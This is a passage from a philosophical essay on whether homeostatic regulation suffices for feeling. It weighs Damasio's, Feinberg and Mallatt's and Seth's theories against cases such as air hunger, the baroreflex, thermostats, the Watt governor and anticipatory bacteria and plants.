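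Lundh objects that feeling has no clear place in LeDoux's theory. LeDoux holds that a person needs the word "fear" to feel fear as such, though not to feel aroused or distressed. Lundh asks whether one would also need words to feel hungry, tired or in pain. The paralysed volunteers could all label their air hunger, but it is hard to believe that an infant who can't breathe feels no distress until it learns a word for it. LeDoux considers the possibility that all mammals have vague, unlabelled feelings. If they do, he needs to explain why a lack of air produces one and a change in blood pressure usually doesn't. He also concedes that mental models in working memory are not sufficient for experience. His account of the circuits shows that one can explain visceral regulation without feeling, which is a problem for anyone who equates the two, but it doesn't show that no visceral circuit produces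 feeling.

### Unfelt by whom?

The claim that homeostasis suffices for feeling could be about each regulating process or about whole systems. If it means that every process that corrects a deviation makes the person feel something, the baroreflex is a counterexample, because it regulates blood pressure without being felt. If it means that anything that regulates itself has *some* feelings, an awake person is not a counterexample, because she feels plenty of other things. A counterexample to this second version would be someone who regulates herself and feels nothing at all. The best candidate is a patient under deep anaesthesia, though she might feel something and not remember it.

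Most people can't tell whether their blood pressure is 120 or 150, even when they pay attention. A defender of the first version might still say that we feel the baroreflex, but so faintly and constantly that we never notice it, as with the hum of a fridge. The two cases differ, though, because people can usually hear the hum once they listen for it.

Someone who thinks that all cells feel could instead reply that the stretch-sensitive neurons in the carotid sinus, or the cells that release insulin, may feel something that the person has no access to. The evidence from humans can't rule this out, because people can report only their own feelings. But this reply doesn't help a homeostatic theory much, because the theory is supposed to explain hunger and breathlessness as the *person* feels them. If the cells that control blood pressure and the cells that control breathing all have feelings,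 the theory must still explain why only the cells that control breathing give rise to feelings in the person.

### Why air hunger and not blood pressure?

A good restriction should explain this contrast. Air's importance to survival can't explain it, since a person whose blood pressure collapses loses consciousness within seconds and may soon die. *Brain responses associated with consciousness of breathlessness* discusses a theory on which consciousness began with "primal emotions", such as hunger for air, that arise from an immediate threat to the organism's existence. A collapse in blood pressure is just as immediate a threat, but people don't feel a corresponding hunger for blood pressure.

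Whether signals reach the brain does not fully explain why some regulation is felt and some is not. The nerve from the carotid sinus also carries signals from the carotid body, a small organ next to it that senses oxygen and carbon dioxide, and both sets of signals reach the nucleus tractus solitarius. *Physiology of nitrogen* reports that people can hold their breath much longer after losing their carotid bodies. The carotid body's signals therefore seem to contribute to a felt urge to breathe, while those from the carotid sinus produce no feeling.

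Perhaps a need is felt when the person has to do something about it. *Air hunger* (2021), a review, says that the sensation alerts us to an unmet need and that the fear and frustration it causes motivate us to act. A person can surface from under water or pull a pillow off her face, but her brainstem usually regulates her blood pressure without her help. *The Affective Dimension of Laboratory Dyspnea* (Banzett, Pedersen and colleagues, 2008) found in 12 healthy volunteers that air hunger is more unpleasant than the effort of breathing hard. This fits the proposal, because someone breathing hard may already be getting enough air. But usefulness can't be the whole explanation. People with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome can still breathe voluntarily, according to *Congenital Central Hypoventilation Syndrome and the PHOX2B Gene* (Patwari, Carroll and colleagues). An urge to breathe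 would help them more than anyone, but they don't have one. A robot that breaks off its work to find a charger also changes its behaviour to meet a need, so if this condition were enough for feeling, the robot would feel its need too.

Alternatively, feeling might begin when the automatic correction falls short. This fits the paralysed volunteers and low glucose, where hormones respond before symptoms appear. It fits long-standing high blood pressure less well, because people feel fine for years while their pressure stays unhealthy. A defender can answer that the baroreflex resets in such people and maintains the higher pressure, so there is no error relative to the new target. That is true, but it means that feeling tracks the brain's current target. Homeostatic theories usually say that feeling tracks what keeps the body alive, and the target can drift away from that.

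Some restrictions on homeostatic theories can't explain why a person feels one of her needs and not another. Being alive, having a nervous system and being at risk of death might help to explain why she feels and a thermostat doesn't, but these are properties of the whole person, present whether her body is regulating her breathing or her blood pressure. Explaining why only some needs are felt requires a condition on the regulating process itself, such as the type of nerve that carries the signal, which Damasio emphasises, or the priority that one need takes over the others, which Solms suggests.

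## Does feeling require a nervous system that maps the body?

Antonio Damasio answers the overgeneration objection by restricting feeling to animals with a nervous system that represents their body. Bacteria, plants and thermostats have no nervous system, so on his theory they feel nothing, however well they regulate themselves or a room. He also emphasises that the nerves carrying signals from inside the body are unusual. These nerves might help explain why people feel some of their needs and not others.

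### Covert and overt knowledge

Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, agree with biopsychists that bacteria and plants sense what happens to them and respond intelligently. But they call this knowledge *covert*, because it is hidden from the creature that benefits from it. They think the intelligence belongs more to the species than to the individual. An *E. coli* cell swims towards aspartate because it inherits machinery that natural selection built over many generations.

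Knowledge becomes *overt* when an organism can make maps and images of parts of itself and so picture its own situation. The Damasios think this requires a nervous system. Much overt knowledge comes as homeostatic feelings, such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being, and subtler feelings of temperature, breathing and heartbeat. An animal learns from these feelings that it exists, how well it is doing and what it might need to do next. The Damasios think consciousness began with them, and that images of the outside world, memory and language built on them later.

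This is also the basis of the Damasios' reply to Reber and Baluška, who hold that all cells are conscious. The Damasios accept that single cells lead complicated lives and even behave socially, but they find nothing in the cellular theory that could produce explicit representations or images. The reply works only if feeling needs such representations, which Reber and Baluška don't accept. It does at least give a reason why feeling should need neurons, which Reber complained was missing.

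If "covert" means "not conscious", then calling a bacterium's knowledge covert only repeats the claim that bacteria don't feel. To support that claim, the Damasios need a test for overt knowledge that doesn't already mention consciousness. The obvious candidate is whether the organism has a map of its own body.

They treat a nervous system as necessary for feeling, since they write that all knowledge is non-conscious in creatures without one. Their theory therefore excludes bacteria and plants rather than leaving them undecided. But they don't say that every nervous system is enough, or how simple one can be.

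### The nerves that sense the body

*The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025) gives the fullest current account of the nerves involved. Many nerve fibres are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation with small gaps. Electrical pulses jump from gap to gap, which makes them fast, and the myelin largely stops chemicals outside the fibre from altering the signal. The fibres that carry signals from the internal organs have little or no myelin. In mammals, around 80% of the fibres in the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem with the heart, lungs, gut and other organs, have none, and the rest have only a thin layer.

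Singer and Damasio describe several ways the body can influence these exposed fibres without synapses, the junctions between neurons. One is volume transmission, in which a chemical drifts through the fluid between cells and acts on any fibre with the right receptors. Its effect may be too weak to trigger a pulse, but a small change in voltage can still travel along the fibre and alter how much transmitter it releases. Singer and Damasio call this graded signalling "analogue" and contrast it with the "digital-like" pulses of insulated fibres. Experiments have linked ATP, serotonin and a few other substances to signalling in the vagus nerve, but such studies are few.

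Another possibility is ephaptic coupling, in which the electric field of one active fibre changes the firing of its neighbours. This is plausible in the vagus nerve, where bare fibres lie tightly packed, but Singer and Damasio say that researchers still need to confirm it in the interoceptive system. The studies they cite looked at other parts of the nervous system, such as the cerebellum and the olfactory system.

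Blood also reaches some of the neurons directly. In most of the brain, the walls of the blood vessels form the blood–brain barrier, which keeps out many molecules, but a few small regions lack this barrier. One of them, the area postrema, detects toxins in the blood and can trigger vomiting. Another, the subfornical organ, senses salt and signals the hypothalamus to adjust the kidneys. Both connect closely with the brain's interoceptive regions, including the nucleus tractus solitarius, the part of the brainstem that also receives blood-pressure signals.

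The Damasios add that the nervous system lies entirely inside the body it senses, a fact they think people overlook. It can therefore change what it senses. After a serious injury, for example, it produces pain but can also respond with chemicals that limit the pain. By contrast, the visual system cannot alter a tree that someone is looking at.

As a result, the Damasios say, nerve and body "co-mingle", and they call this *the* main feature responsible for homeostatic feelings. Singer and Damasio distinguish a "feeling mind", which depends on these exposed nerves, from a "modern mind" of perception, reasoning and language, which depends mostly on insulated ones.

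### Is representing the body enough?

In this theory, the claim that the nervous system "maps" the body can mean two things. It can mean that the brain represents the body's state, as a weather map represents rain, or that nerves and flesh physically mix, with no sharp boundary between the signal and its source. Damasio has described it both ways. *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking* (Damasio and Damasio) calls feelings the "mental translation" of processes in the body, which sounds like representation. But *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious* (Lundh, 2025), a review of Damasio's 2021 book of the same name, quotes him as denying that interoception is "a plain perceptual representation of the body". The two claims need separate tests, because a machine can represent its own state without having any flesh.

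Ran, Boettcher and colleagues (2022) came close to testing the first claim directly in *A brainstem map for visceral sensations*, although they were not studying feeling. They inflated small balloons in the stomachs and intestines of mice and ran water through their larynxes while recording from about 2,800 neurons at a time in the nucleus tractus solitarius. About 90% of the neurons that responded did so to only one organ. Neurons for different organs clustered in different places, roughly in the order of the organs in the body. When the researchers cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm, the responses to a stretched stomach disappeared.

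Singer and Damasio cite this study as evidence that the nucleus maps the internal organs, and they call the nucleus the first central hub for representing the self. But Ran and colleagues' mice were under anaesthesia, because the brain of an awake mouse moved too much to record. The map also stayed the same under different anaesthetics. So the brain can hold an orderly, accurate map of the gut while the animal presumably feels nothing.

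A defender can reply that this map is only a first stage, and that the signals must reach other regions of an awake brain before the animal feels anything. That is plausible, since anaesthetics disrupt much of the rest of the brain. However, the baroreflex also sends its signals to this nucleus in awake people, who don't feel their blood pressure. If a further stage turns a map into a feeling, defenders of the theory should explain what happens at that stage.

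Machines raise the same problem. Many cars measure the pressure in each tyre and display the readings on a diagram of the car, which is a map of the car's own body, though one could object that the diagram is there for the driver. A walking robot models its own posture from sensors in its joints and uses the model itself to keep its balance. If the robot also monitors its battery and recharges when it needs to, it has both homeostasis and a representation of its own state. The Damasios could say that such a representation is not "explicit" in the way that matters, but they would then have to explain what "explicit" means without requiring the robot to be aware of its map.

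### Does it matter that nerves and flesh mix?

The second claim gives a clear reason to exclude the robot, whose sensors and wires don't mix with living tissue. But we should first ask whether the mixing explains anything about human feeling.

The mixing doesn't explain why people feel air hunger but not blood pressure. The oxygen and pressure sensors in the neck both use some thinly insulated fibres and some bare ones, so the type of fibre can't explain the difference.

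Singer and Damasio suggest that the vagus nerve mainly carries signals about normal bodily functions, while the spinal cord carries urgent signals such as pain. The vagus nerve is their main example of mixing, so if mixing were enough to make us feel a signal, the vagus nerve should produce vivid feelings, but we don't notice most of what it carries. The fibres that carry pain are also bare or thinly insulated, so exposure to the surrounding tissue may still contribute to pain. But something else must separate pain from the many signals in similar fibres that we never feel.

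The sense of smell is another awkward case, because the fibres that run from the nose to the brain have no myelin and lie in tight bundles, but carry information about the outside world. This blurs the line between an exposed "feeling mind" and an insulated mind that deals with the outside world, even though a defender might welcome the example because smells are often delicious or disgusting.

Bare nerve fibres are also normal in much of the animal kingdom. Octopuses, insects and roundworms have no true myelin, and neither do lampreys, which are vertebrates. If the lack of insulation were enough for feeling, every neuron in a roundworm would meet the condition, and Damasio would have to accept that very simple animals feel. He might be willing to, since Lundh quotes him as suggesting that feeling began as "a timid conversation" between body chemistry and an early nervous system, in creatures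 far simpler than us, and that it produced plain well-being and basic discomfort. But this suggestion doesn't specify which living animals are too simple to feel.

Taken further, the idea supports attributing feeling to bacteria. In *E. coli*, the signalling proteins float in the same fluid as the rest of the cell's chemistry, with nothing to insulate one from the other. The Damasios exclude bacteria because they think one of the two things that mix must be a nervous system. The reason for this requirement is that a nervous system can represent the body, which is the first claim again. Perhaps feeling requires both representation and mixing, but the two don't seem to be enough, since blood-pressure signals seem to involve both and we don't feel them.

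### Why should a map of the body feel like anything?

Singer and Damasio answer mainly by appealing to the function of feelings. They say that an animal "spontaneously" knows its homeostatic feelings, and that feelings it didn't know about could not guide its responses. For example, someone who feels thirsty looks for water, and someone who feels ill goes to bed.

But unfelt signals, such as those in the baroreflex, guide useful responses too. Singer and Damasio's answer gives a good reason why evolution would preserve feelings once animals had them, but it doesn't explain how a map of the body becomes a feeling.

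Damasio's other answer is that feeling differs from looking at a map. In perception, he says, the perceiver is separate from the thing perceived, but in feeling this division breaks down because body and brain form a unity. Lundh illustrates the point by saying that to feel tired *is* to be tired, and that nobody feels tired and then finds out they were wrong.

It seems right that we cannot be wrong about the feeling itself, but we can certainly be wrong about the body. People who have lost a leg often feel pain in the missing foot. The pain is real, but the foot is not there to mix with the nerves that once served it. A defender can say that the rest of the body still contributes to the pain. Even so, the brain can evidently represent a part of the body as hurting when that part no longer exists, so feelings can misrepresent the body much as perceptions can misrepresent the world.

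The two-way exchange between brain and body doesn't solve the overgeneration problem either. The Damasios are right that we have no similar relation to the outside world, but machines often have one to their own internal parts, as a laptop does when it cools its processor.

Chalmers asked why physical processes in the brain should give rise to experience, and Damasio replied that this is "the wrong question" because the rest of the body contributes too. It may well contribute, but it is no easier to explain why processes in the brain and the gut should give rise to experience. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms argues instead that it is perverse to ask why the arousal of feeling doesn't go on without any feeling. There can't be an unfelt feeling in this sense, but a homeostatic theorist still has to explain why a particular process in the brainstem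 is the arousal of *feeling* and not just arousal.

Lundh notes that Damasio changed his view on whether all feelings are conscious. In an earlier book, Damasio argued that some are not, since people sometimes realise that they have been anxious for a while. On that view, something further had to happen before such a feeling became conscious. In the 2021 book, he says that all feelings are conscious. This removes the extra step only by not counting a state as a feeling until it is conscious, so the theory must still explain how a bodily map becomes conscious.

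### Fechner's flutes

Even if nerves produce feeling in animals, something else might produce it in plants. Gustav Fechner, the physicist who founded the experimental measurement of sensation, argued this in 1848 in *Nanna*, a book on the mental life of plants. Parovel (2026) reports in *G. T. Fechner (1848)* that Fechner pointed out that violins and pianos need strings to make music, but flutes and organ pipes don't. Plants also feed and respire without nerves, and Fechner asked why feeling alone should require them.

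Parovel adds that plants use several of the same signalling chemicals as animal nervous systems, including glutamate and GABA, and that they send electrical signals over long distances. Plants therefore have some of the means to carry information around their bodies.

The argument shows that an organism without nerves doesn't *obviously* lack feeling, but it gives much less reason to believe that plants feel. We can hear that flutes make music, but nobody has an independent way to detect feeling in a lily. Respiration is also easy to identify in organisms without nerves, because anything that takes in oxygen and uses it to release energy from food is respiring. We have no similar account of what an organism must do to feel.

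If the Damasios are right that the relevant function is mapping the body, we can ask whether plants perform it without a nervous system. Plants have no central place where such a map could form, but Fechner thought they didn't need one. He compared the whole plant to an eardrum because the wind shakes it down to its roots. But an eardrum only vibrates, and hearing also requires the rest of the ear and the brain.

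If nerves are only one way to produce feeling, as Fechner argues, then wires and chips may be another. Someone who uses his argument to defend the claim that plants can feel needs a separate reason to deny that robots can.

### Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria

Todd Feinberg, a psychiatrist, and Jon Mallatt, a biologist, also restrict feeling to animals with nervous systems, but put less weight on mapping the inside of the body. In vision, neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring points in the brain. Feinberg's *Neurobiological emergentism* holds that hunger, pain and emotion don't require such precise mapping and involve more widely distributed parts of the brain. Ran and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. Neurons for the stomach and the start of the intestine formed separate clusters, although the balloons were only about 3 millimetres apart. But neurons for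 two stretches of intestine several centimetres apart were largely intermingled. The brainstem map seems to reflect which organ a signal comes from more than its exact location.

Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, start from two assumptions:

1. If an animal's brain brings together detailed maps of its surroundings from several senses, the animal consciously experiences an image of those surroundings.
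2. If an animal can learn complex new behaviour from reward and punishment, it has good and bad feelings.

The second assumption requires complex learning because, according to *Debunking a myth*, which Mallatt co-wrote, simple learning from reward can happen without consciousness. The animal must learn a new behaviour that uses its whole body, as when a rat learns to walk to a lever and press it for food. Mallatt and his co-authors count this as double evidence of feeling, because the reward first attracts the animal and the memory of the reward later motivates it.

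Feinberg and Mallatt conclude that only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods meet both criteria. They then list other features that these animals share, including many types of neuron, elaborate sense organs, brain regions that exchange signals in both directions, circuits that code events as good or bad, and probably more than 100,000 neurons. In the 2025 version of the theory, Feinberg adds velvet worms. He places animals with simpler nervous systems, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, sea slugs and the small fish-like lancelet, between organisms that only sense and animals that feel, and calls them "presentient".

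*Designing Brains for Pain* objects that complex behaviour is poor evidence of feeling. For example, male fruit flies can perform their courtship ritual without their heads. But courtship is innate, so the example doesn't count directly against a criterion based on *learning*. The paper's stronger objection is that there is no evidence that complex learning in insects involves feeling. This challenges Feinberg and Mallatt's assumption that it does, which they support mainly by analogy with humans, in whom reward and punishment go with pleasure and displeasure.

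Both assumptions give sufficient conditions for feeling, not necessary ones, so they give grounds for counting an animal as conscious but not for ruling one out. Feinberg and Mallatt nevertheless describe consciousness as confined to the three groups. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* also treats a sufficient condition as necessary when it infers that consciousness requires sensory maps from the premise that animals with such maps are conscious, though it does call its premises tentative and open to refutation.

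Feinberg and Mallatt have one separate argument for excluding simpler animals. They say that a roundworm reacts only to what it currently senses, so if it loses a scent trail it can only search without a target. This is a good reason to doubt that the worm has a mental image of its surroundings, but it is little evidence about whether the worm feels hungry, because a person lost in thick fog can still feel very hungry.

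The number of neurons doesn't reliably separate animals that feel from those that don't. Feinberg reports that a lancelet may have more than 20,000 neurons, while *Megaphragma mymaripenne*, a wasp about a fifth of a millimetre long, has only about 7,400. Yet he counts all arthropods, including the wasp, as feeling and the lancelet as presentient. He could reply that organisation matters more than number. Feinberg and Mallatt point out that the cerebellum works without consciousness, although it contains most of the neurons in the human brain, and they suggest this is because its parts don't communicate with one another enough. But the more the theory relies on organisation, the less clear it is why the organised parts have to be neurons.

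### What if the tissue matters?

Damasio and Feinberg both think it matters what a mind is made of. Lundh quotes Damasio as calling it "bizarre" to think that minds don't depend on the substrate that supports them. Feinberg is more cautious, but he sees a strong possibility that feeling requires the biological features of life as well as a complex brain. He argues that what an organ can do always depends on its parts, as breathing depends on the tiny air sacs in the lungs.

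Human lungs need air sacs to put oxygen into the blood, but during heart surgery a machine can do this without them. A function can therefore depend on certain parts in one system without needing them in every system. Feinberg and Mallatt accept something similar about brains. They think consciousness evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, whose brains are arranged differently. All three kinds of brain are made of neurons, but so is every other brain that has evolved, so this doesn't show whether consciousness requires neurons.

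Singer and Damasio make a narrower argument about artificial intelligence. They say that today's systems rely on fast digital processing and can't easily reproduce the slow, continuous signalling of interoception. But they also say that digital computers can imitate analogue behaviour, though less efficiently, and they describe new devices that retain traces of earlier signals, much as neurons do. Their argument is therefore a reason to doubt only present designs. Being analogue can't be enough for feeling anyway, since the metal strip in an old-fashioned thermostat bends continuously with the temperature. *Subjectivity "Demystified"* similarly claims that animals' sensory maps are more unified and complex than anything computers can achieve, but engineers could reduce that difference too.

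Damasio doesn't seem to rule out machines that feel permanently, as he and Kingson Man have proposed building robots with vulnerable bodies. His theory would do so only if it showed that feeling requires living tissue. Replacing someone's interoceptive nerves with insulated wires that delivered the same pattern of signals to the brain could help test this. If the person stopped feeling hunger, the mixing of nerve and flesh would look important. If they still felt it, the mixing outside the brain would seem unnecessary. Nobody can do this yet, and even a clear result wouldn't settle whether the brain itself could be made of something other than neurons.

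| Condition | Bacteria and plants | Roundworms and lancelets | Room thermostat | Robot that monitors itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representing one's own state is enough | undecided, unless chemical signals count | admitted, if they represent their own state | undecided | admitted |
| A nervous system that represents the body and mixes with it is necessary (the Damasios) | excluded | undecided | excluded | excluded |
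| A complex living brain is necessary (Feinberg) | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |

The immune system has no nervous system of its own, so the Damasios' and Feinberg's conditions exclude it as a separate feeler, although its signals may affect how the animal feels. The simulated agent's needs are numbers in a program. If a program represents its own state by keeping track of such numbers, the agent is as good a candidate for feeling as the robot under the first condition. The other two conditions still exclude it.

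## Does feeling require prediction?

Anil Seth thinks that feelings are predictions the brain makes about the body in order to control it. He draws on a mathematical theory that uses "prediction" so broadly that even a thermostat that turns on the heat only after the room gets cold counts as predicting. So requiring prediction in this sense doesn't answer the overgeneration objection.

### Prediction error and free energy

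A prediction error is the difference between the signal a system predicts and the signal it receives. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth describes how brains might use such errors to perceive. The brain guesses what is causing its sensory signals, predicts which signals should arrive if the guess is right, and revises the guess when different ones arrive. For example, someone in a dark hallway may see a stranger by the door, take a step closer and see a coat on a hook. On this view, called predictive processing, what a person sees at each moment is the brain's best guess.

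The brain can also reduce a prediction error by acting, which is part of what Seth and others call active inference. If it predicts a body temperature of 37 °C and receives signals indicating 36 °C, it could lower the prediction, but it does better to make the body shiver until the signals match. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) explain in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* that an organism that only revised its predictions to fit whatever happened wouldn't survive long. It has to act to keep vital variables near their predicted values.

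Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, extended this idea from brains to all living things. His free energy principle starts from the fact that an organism can survive in only a few of its possible states. A fish, for example, needs to be in water. In information theory, the *surprise* of a signal *s* is −ln *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is how probable the signal is for that kind of organism. If a fish receives signals typical of dry land one time in a thousand, their surprise is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. The surprise of signals typical of water is close to 0. An organism that keeps its average surprise low therefore tends to stay in states where it can live.

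No organism could work out surprise directly, because it would have to consider everything outside it that might have produced the signal. Free energy is a substitute:

*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

*D* measures how far the organism's guess about the causes of the signal is from the best possible guess. *D* is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and keeping free energy low keeps surprise low. The formula contains surprise, but one can rearrange it to depend only on the organism's signals and internal states. If all the uncertainties follow bell curves, free energy reduces to a sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by its reliability.

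Corcoran and colleagues say that even single-celled organisms "expect" to be in certain states, but that these expectations are abstract and not conscious. Anil Seth says in a Quanta Magazine interview, *Anil Seth Finds Consciousness in Life's Push Against Entropy*, that the free energy principle "is not itself a theory about consciousness". Anyone who thinks that reducing free energy produces feeling therefore needs a further argument.

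### Markov blankets

Friston's theory also needs a way to separate an organism from its surroundings. It uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that stands between the inside of a system and the outside. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, define it by a statistical condition, which one can write as

*p*(inside | blanket, outside) = *p*(inside | blanket)

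Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by finding out about the outside. In a simplified bacterium, the blanket consists of the receptors, through which the surroundings affect the cell, and the motors, through which the cell affects its surroundings.

A thermostat has something like a Markov blanket. If you know the temperature at its sensor, learning that somebody has opened a window doesn't help you predict what the thermostat will do now. Having a Markov blanket therefore can't distinguish things that feel from things that don't.

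Seth and colleagues were responding to a paper by Jelle Bruineberg and others, who warned against confusing blankets that scientists use as tools of analysis with actual boundaries such as cell membranes. Seth and colleagues agree that this is a danger but think there is a continuum between the two. A scientist can make a model more realistic by adding, for instance, the way a cell produces its own membrane. This seems reasonable, but then the added biology, rather than the blanket, distinguishes a cell from a thermostat.

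### Predicting the body in order to control it

Seth applies predictive processing to the inside of the body. The brain receives signals from the heart, the gut and other organs and guesses what state the body is in. He thinks emotions and moods may depend on these guesses. The brain uses predictions about the body mainly to control it, whereas predictions in vision serve mainly to find out what is there. A prediction such as "core temperature is 37 °C" acts as a set point. Seth told Quanta Magazine that something is easier to control if you can predict how it will behave.

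He thinks this explains why seeing and feeling are so different. Visual experience presents objects in space, which suits a process for finding out what is there, while emotions are good or bad, which suits one for regulating the body. He also suggests that a minimal, shapeless feeling of being alive may underlie all other experiences.

This account fits air hunger well. The paralysed volunteers' brainstems presumably signalled for more breath than the machine delivered, a prediction error the volunteers couldn't reduce. Blood pressure is harder for it to explain. Seth's example of allostasis is the rise in blood pressure that stops people from fainting when they stand up. This rise controls the body in advance of a need, but conscious people with working brains don't feel it.

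Seth could answer that a prediction is felt only if it contributes to a wider process. He suggests that every conscious experience brings together signals from the body and the surroundings to coordinate regulation and action. Perhaps the control of blood pressure doesn't contribute to this process, but it isn't obvious why not, since standing up involves the eyes, the sense of balance and the legs as well as the heart.

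A more basic limitation is that Seth's explanation starts from creatures that are already conscious. He wants to explain particular features of experience, such as why emotions feel good or bad, and hopes that the larger mystery of consciousness will fade as he does so. He compares this to how the mystery of life faded as biologists explained processes such as metabolism and reproduction. This is a sensible research strategy, but explaining why human emotions have valence doesn't tell us whether a bacterium that regulates itself has any experience at all, and answering the overgeneration objection requires settling that.

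### What Seth leaves open

Seth doesn't claim that everything that predicts is conscious. He defends biological naturalism, by which he means that nothing can be conscious unless it is alive, though some living things may not be conscious. This excludes thermostats, but it does so because they aren't alive. (One of his reasons for thinking that life matters is that cells continually produce their own parts.)

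He is less definite about bacteria and plants. In his *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* article, he writes that nothing he has said endorses the view that all life is conscious, which is weaker than saying that the view is false. He acknowledges but doesn't try to answer the question of what distinguishes conscious from non-conscious living things. He suggests only that some forms of life might not need to integrate many kinds of signal to survive, but he also refers readers to Nick Lane, who thinks that a bacterium's membrane potential already combines information about the whole cell.

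The suggestion is also hard to apply. *E. coli* senses several chemicals, temperature and acidity, and all of these affect the same motors. A plant's guard cells combine signals about light, carbon dioxide and drought. If this counts as integrating many kinds of signal, bacteria and plants may qualify as conscious. If it doesn't, Seth would have to say what further kind of integration is necessary. For now, his theory excludes thermostats but doesn't settle whether bacteria and plants are conscious.

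### A thermostat that reduces prediction error

Suppose a theorist drops the requirement of life and says that reducing prediction error is enough for feeling. Consider a thermostat that senses 18 °C and has a set point of 20. We can describe it as an agent that prefers 20 °C and has to estimate the temperature of the room. Let *s* be the sensed temperature, *p* the preferred temperature and *μ* the estimate. If the sensor and the preference count equally, each with a variance of 1, the error term in the free energy is

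*E* = ½[(*s* − *μ*)² + (*μ* − *p*)²]

An estimate of 18 matches the sensor but is 2 degrees from the preference, so *E* = ½(0 + 4) = 2. An estimate of 20 also gives *E* = 2. The best estimate is 19, which gives *E* = ½(1 + 1) = 1. Changing the estimate can't reduce the error further, but heating the room can. When the room reaches 19 °C, the best estimate is 19.5 and *E* is 0.25. At 20 °C, *E* is 0.

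The thermostat therefore reduces prediction error by acting, as an organism does in active inference. The mathematics is correct, but no part of the thermostat has the value 19. We added that estimate to describe the thermostat in this way, and it adds very little to the description. If the preference counts 99 times as much as the sensor, the best estimate is 19.98, and with even greater weights it is practically equal to the set point. The only error left is then the difference between the sensor reading of 18 and the set point of 20, which any thermostat corrects.

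*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) makes this point formally about the Watt governor, a device that steadies the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

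Baltieri and colleagues first wrote down a model that the governor might use if it were an agent. This agent observes the angle of the arms, treats it as uncertain evidence about the engine, and assumes that the engine tends to return to a state with a particular angle, *ψ*₀. They then derived how the agent should act to reduce its free energy. If the agent assumes that the engine returns to this state very quickly, its estimate becomes *ψ*₀, much as the thermostat's estimate became 20. With suitable values for the remaining constants, the agent's rule for acting turns out to be

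d*ω*/d*t* = −sin(*ψ*₀) · (*k*/*I*) · (*ψ* − *ψ*₀)

where *ω* is the engine's speed, *ψ* the current angle of the arms, *I* the flywheel's resistance to changes of speed, and *k* a constant that relates the position of the balls to the engine's torque. This is also the standard engineering equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium, which nobody needed the idea of prediction to derive.

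Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the model belongs to the observer, and that looking for it inside the governor would be a category mistake. One could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They suggest that virtually any system can be described in terms of prediction error, so such a description may not explain much about minds.

In their equations, the engine's steady speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its load, so a 21% heavier load slows the engine by about 9%, and the arms settle at a lower angle. The governor "predicts" an angle only in the sense that its arms settle at whichever angle balances the present load, and no part of the governor stores that angle.

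### Good regulators and models

An older theorem may seem to show that regulators need models after all. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, two researchers in cybernetics, published a proof that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Suppose that a regulator keeps some outcome as constant as possible. If it sometimes gave different responses to the same state of the system, then either the outcome would vary more than necessary or the extra responses would make no difference. So the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. If *r* is the response and *s* the state of the system, then

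*r* = *h*(*s*)

for some function *h*. By a "model", Conant and Ashby mean only a mapping of this kind. Imagine a heater that runs on high when it is freezing outside, on low when it is cool and not at all when it is warm. It is a model of the weather in their sense, although it has no memory and forecasts nothing.

The 2025 paper *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* uses a more sophisticated notion of a model. It shows that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates in response to what it senses. But here too, the model comes from the observer's interpretation. Neither theorem gives us reason to think that regulators feel.

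Seth and colleagues similarly say that the governor *is* a model of its environment, from an observer's point of view, but doesn't *have* one. A brain that generates predictions and compares them with its signals does have a model, and they suggest that this could be important for imagination, voluntary action and perhaps the difference between conscious and unconscious perception. They recommend deciding whether a system has a model by asking whether that hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions, and they add that having a model is a matter of degree.

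### Anticipation without a brain

Some bacteria and plants prepare for changes that haven't happened yet, so they do better on this test than one might expect. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's gut, it first gets warmer and then runs short of oxygen. In 2008, Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie reported that warming the bacteria from 25 to 37 °C made them turn down many of the genes they use to live on oxygen, even though there was still plenty of it. The researchers then grew bacteria in conditions where oxygen rose after warming. In fewer than 100 generations, warming had much less effect on these genes.

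Amir Mitchell and colleagues found something similar with sugars in 2009. As *E. coli* moves through the gut, it usually meets lactose before maltose. Lactose partly switches on the genes for using maltose, so the bacterium is ready when maltose arrives. Maltose doesn't switch on the genes for using lactose. In bacteria that had lived with lactose but no maltose for 500 generations, this early response had largely disappeared.

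Plants can adjust to a change that comes at an unusual time. During the day, thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed common in laboratories, stores energy as starch, which it lives on at night. It uses the starch at a steady rate, and about 95% has gone by dawn. In 2013, Antonio Scialdone and colleagues looked at what happens when night falls early, after 8 hours of light instead of 12. The plants used their starch more slowly from the start of the night, and it still lasted until about the usual time of dawn. The researchers proposed that the plant in effect performs a division:

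rate of use = starch left / time until expected dawn

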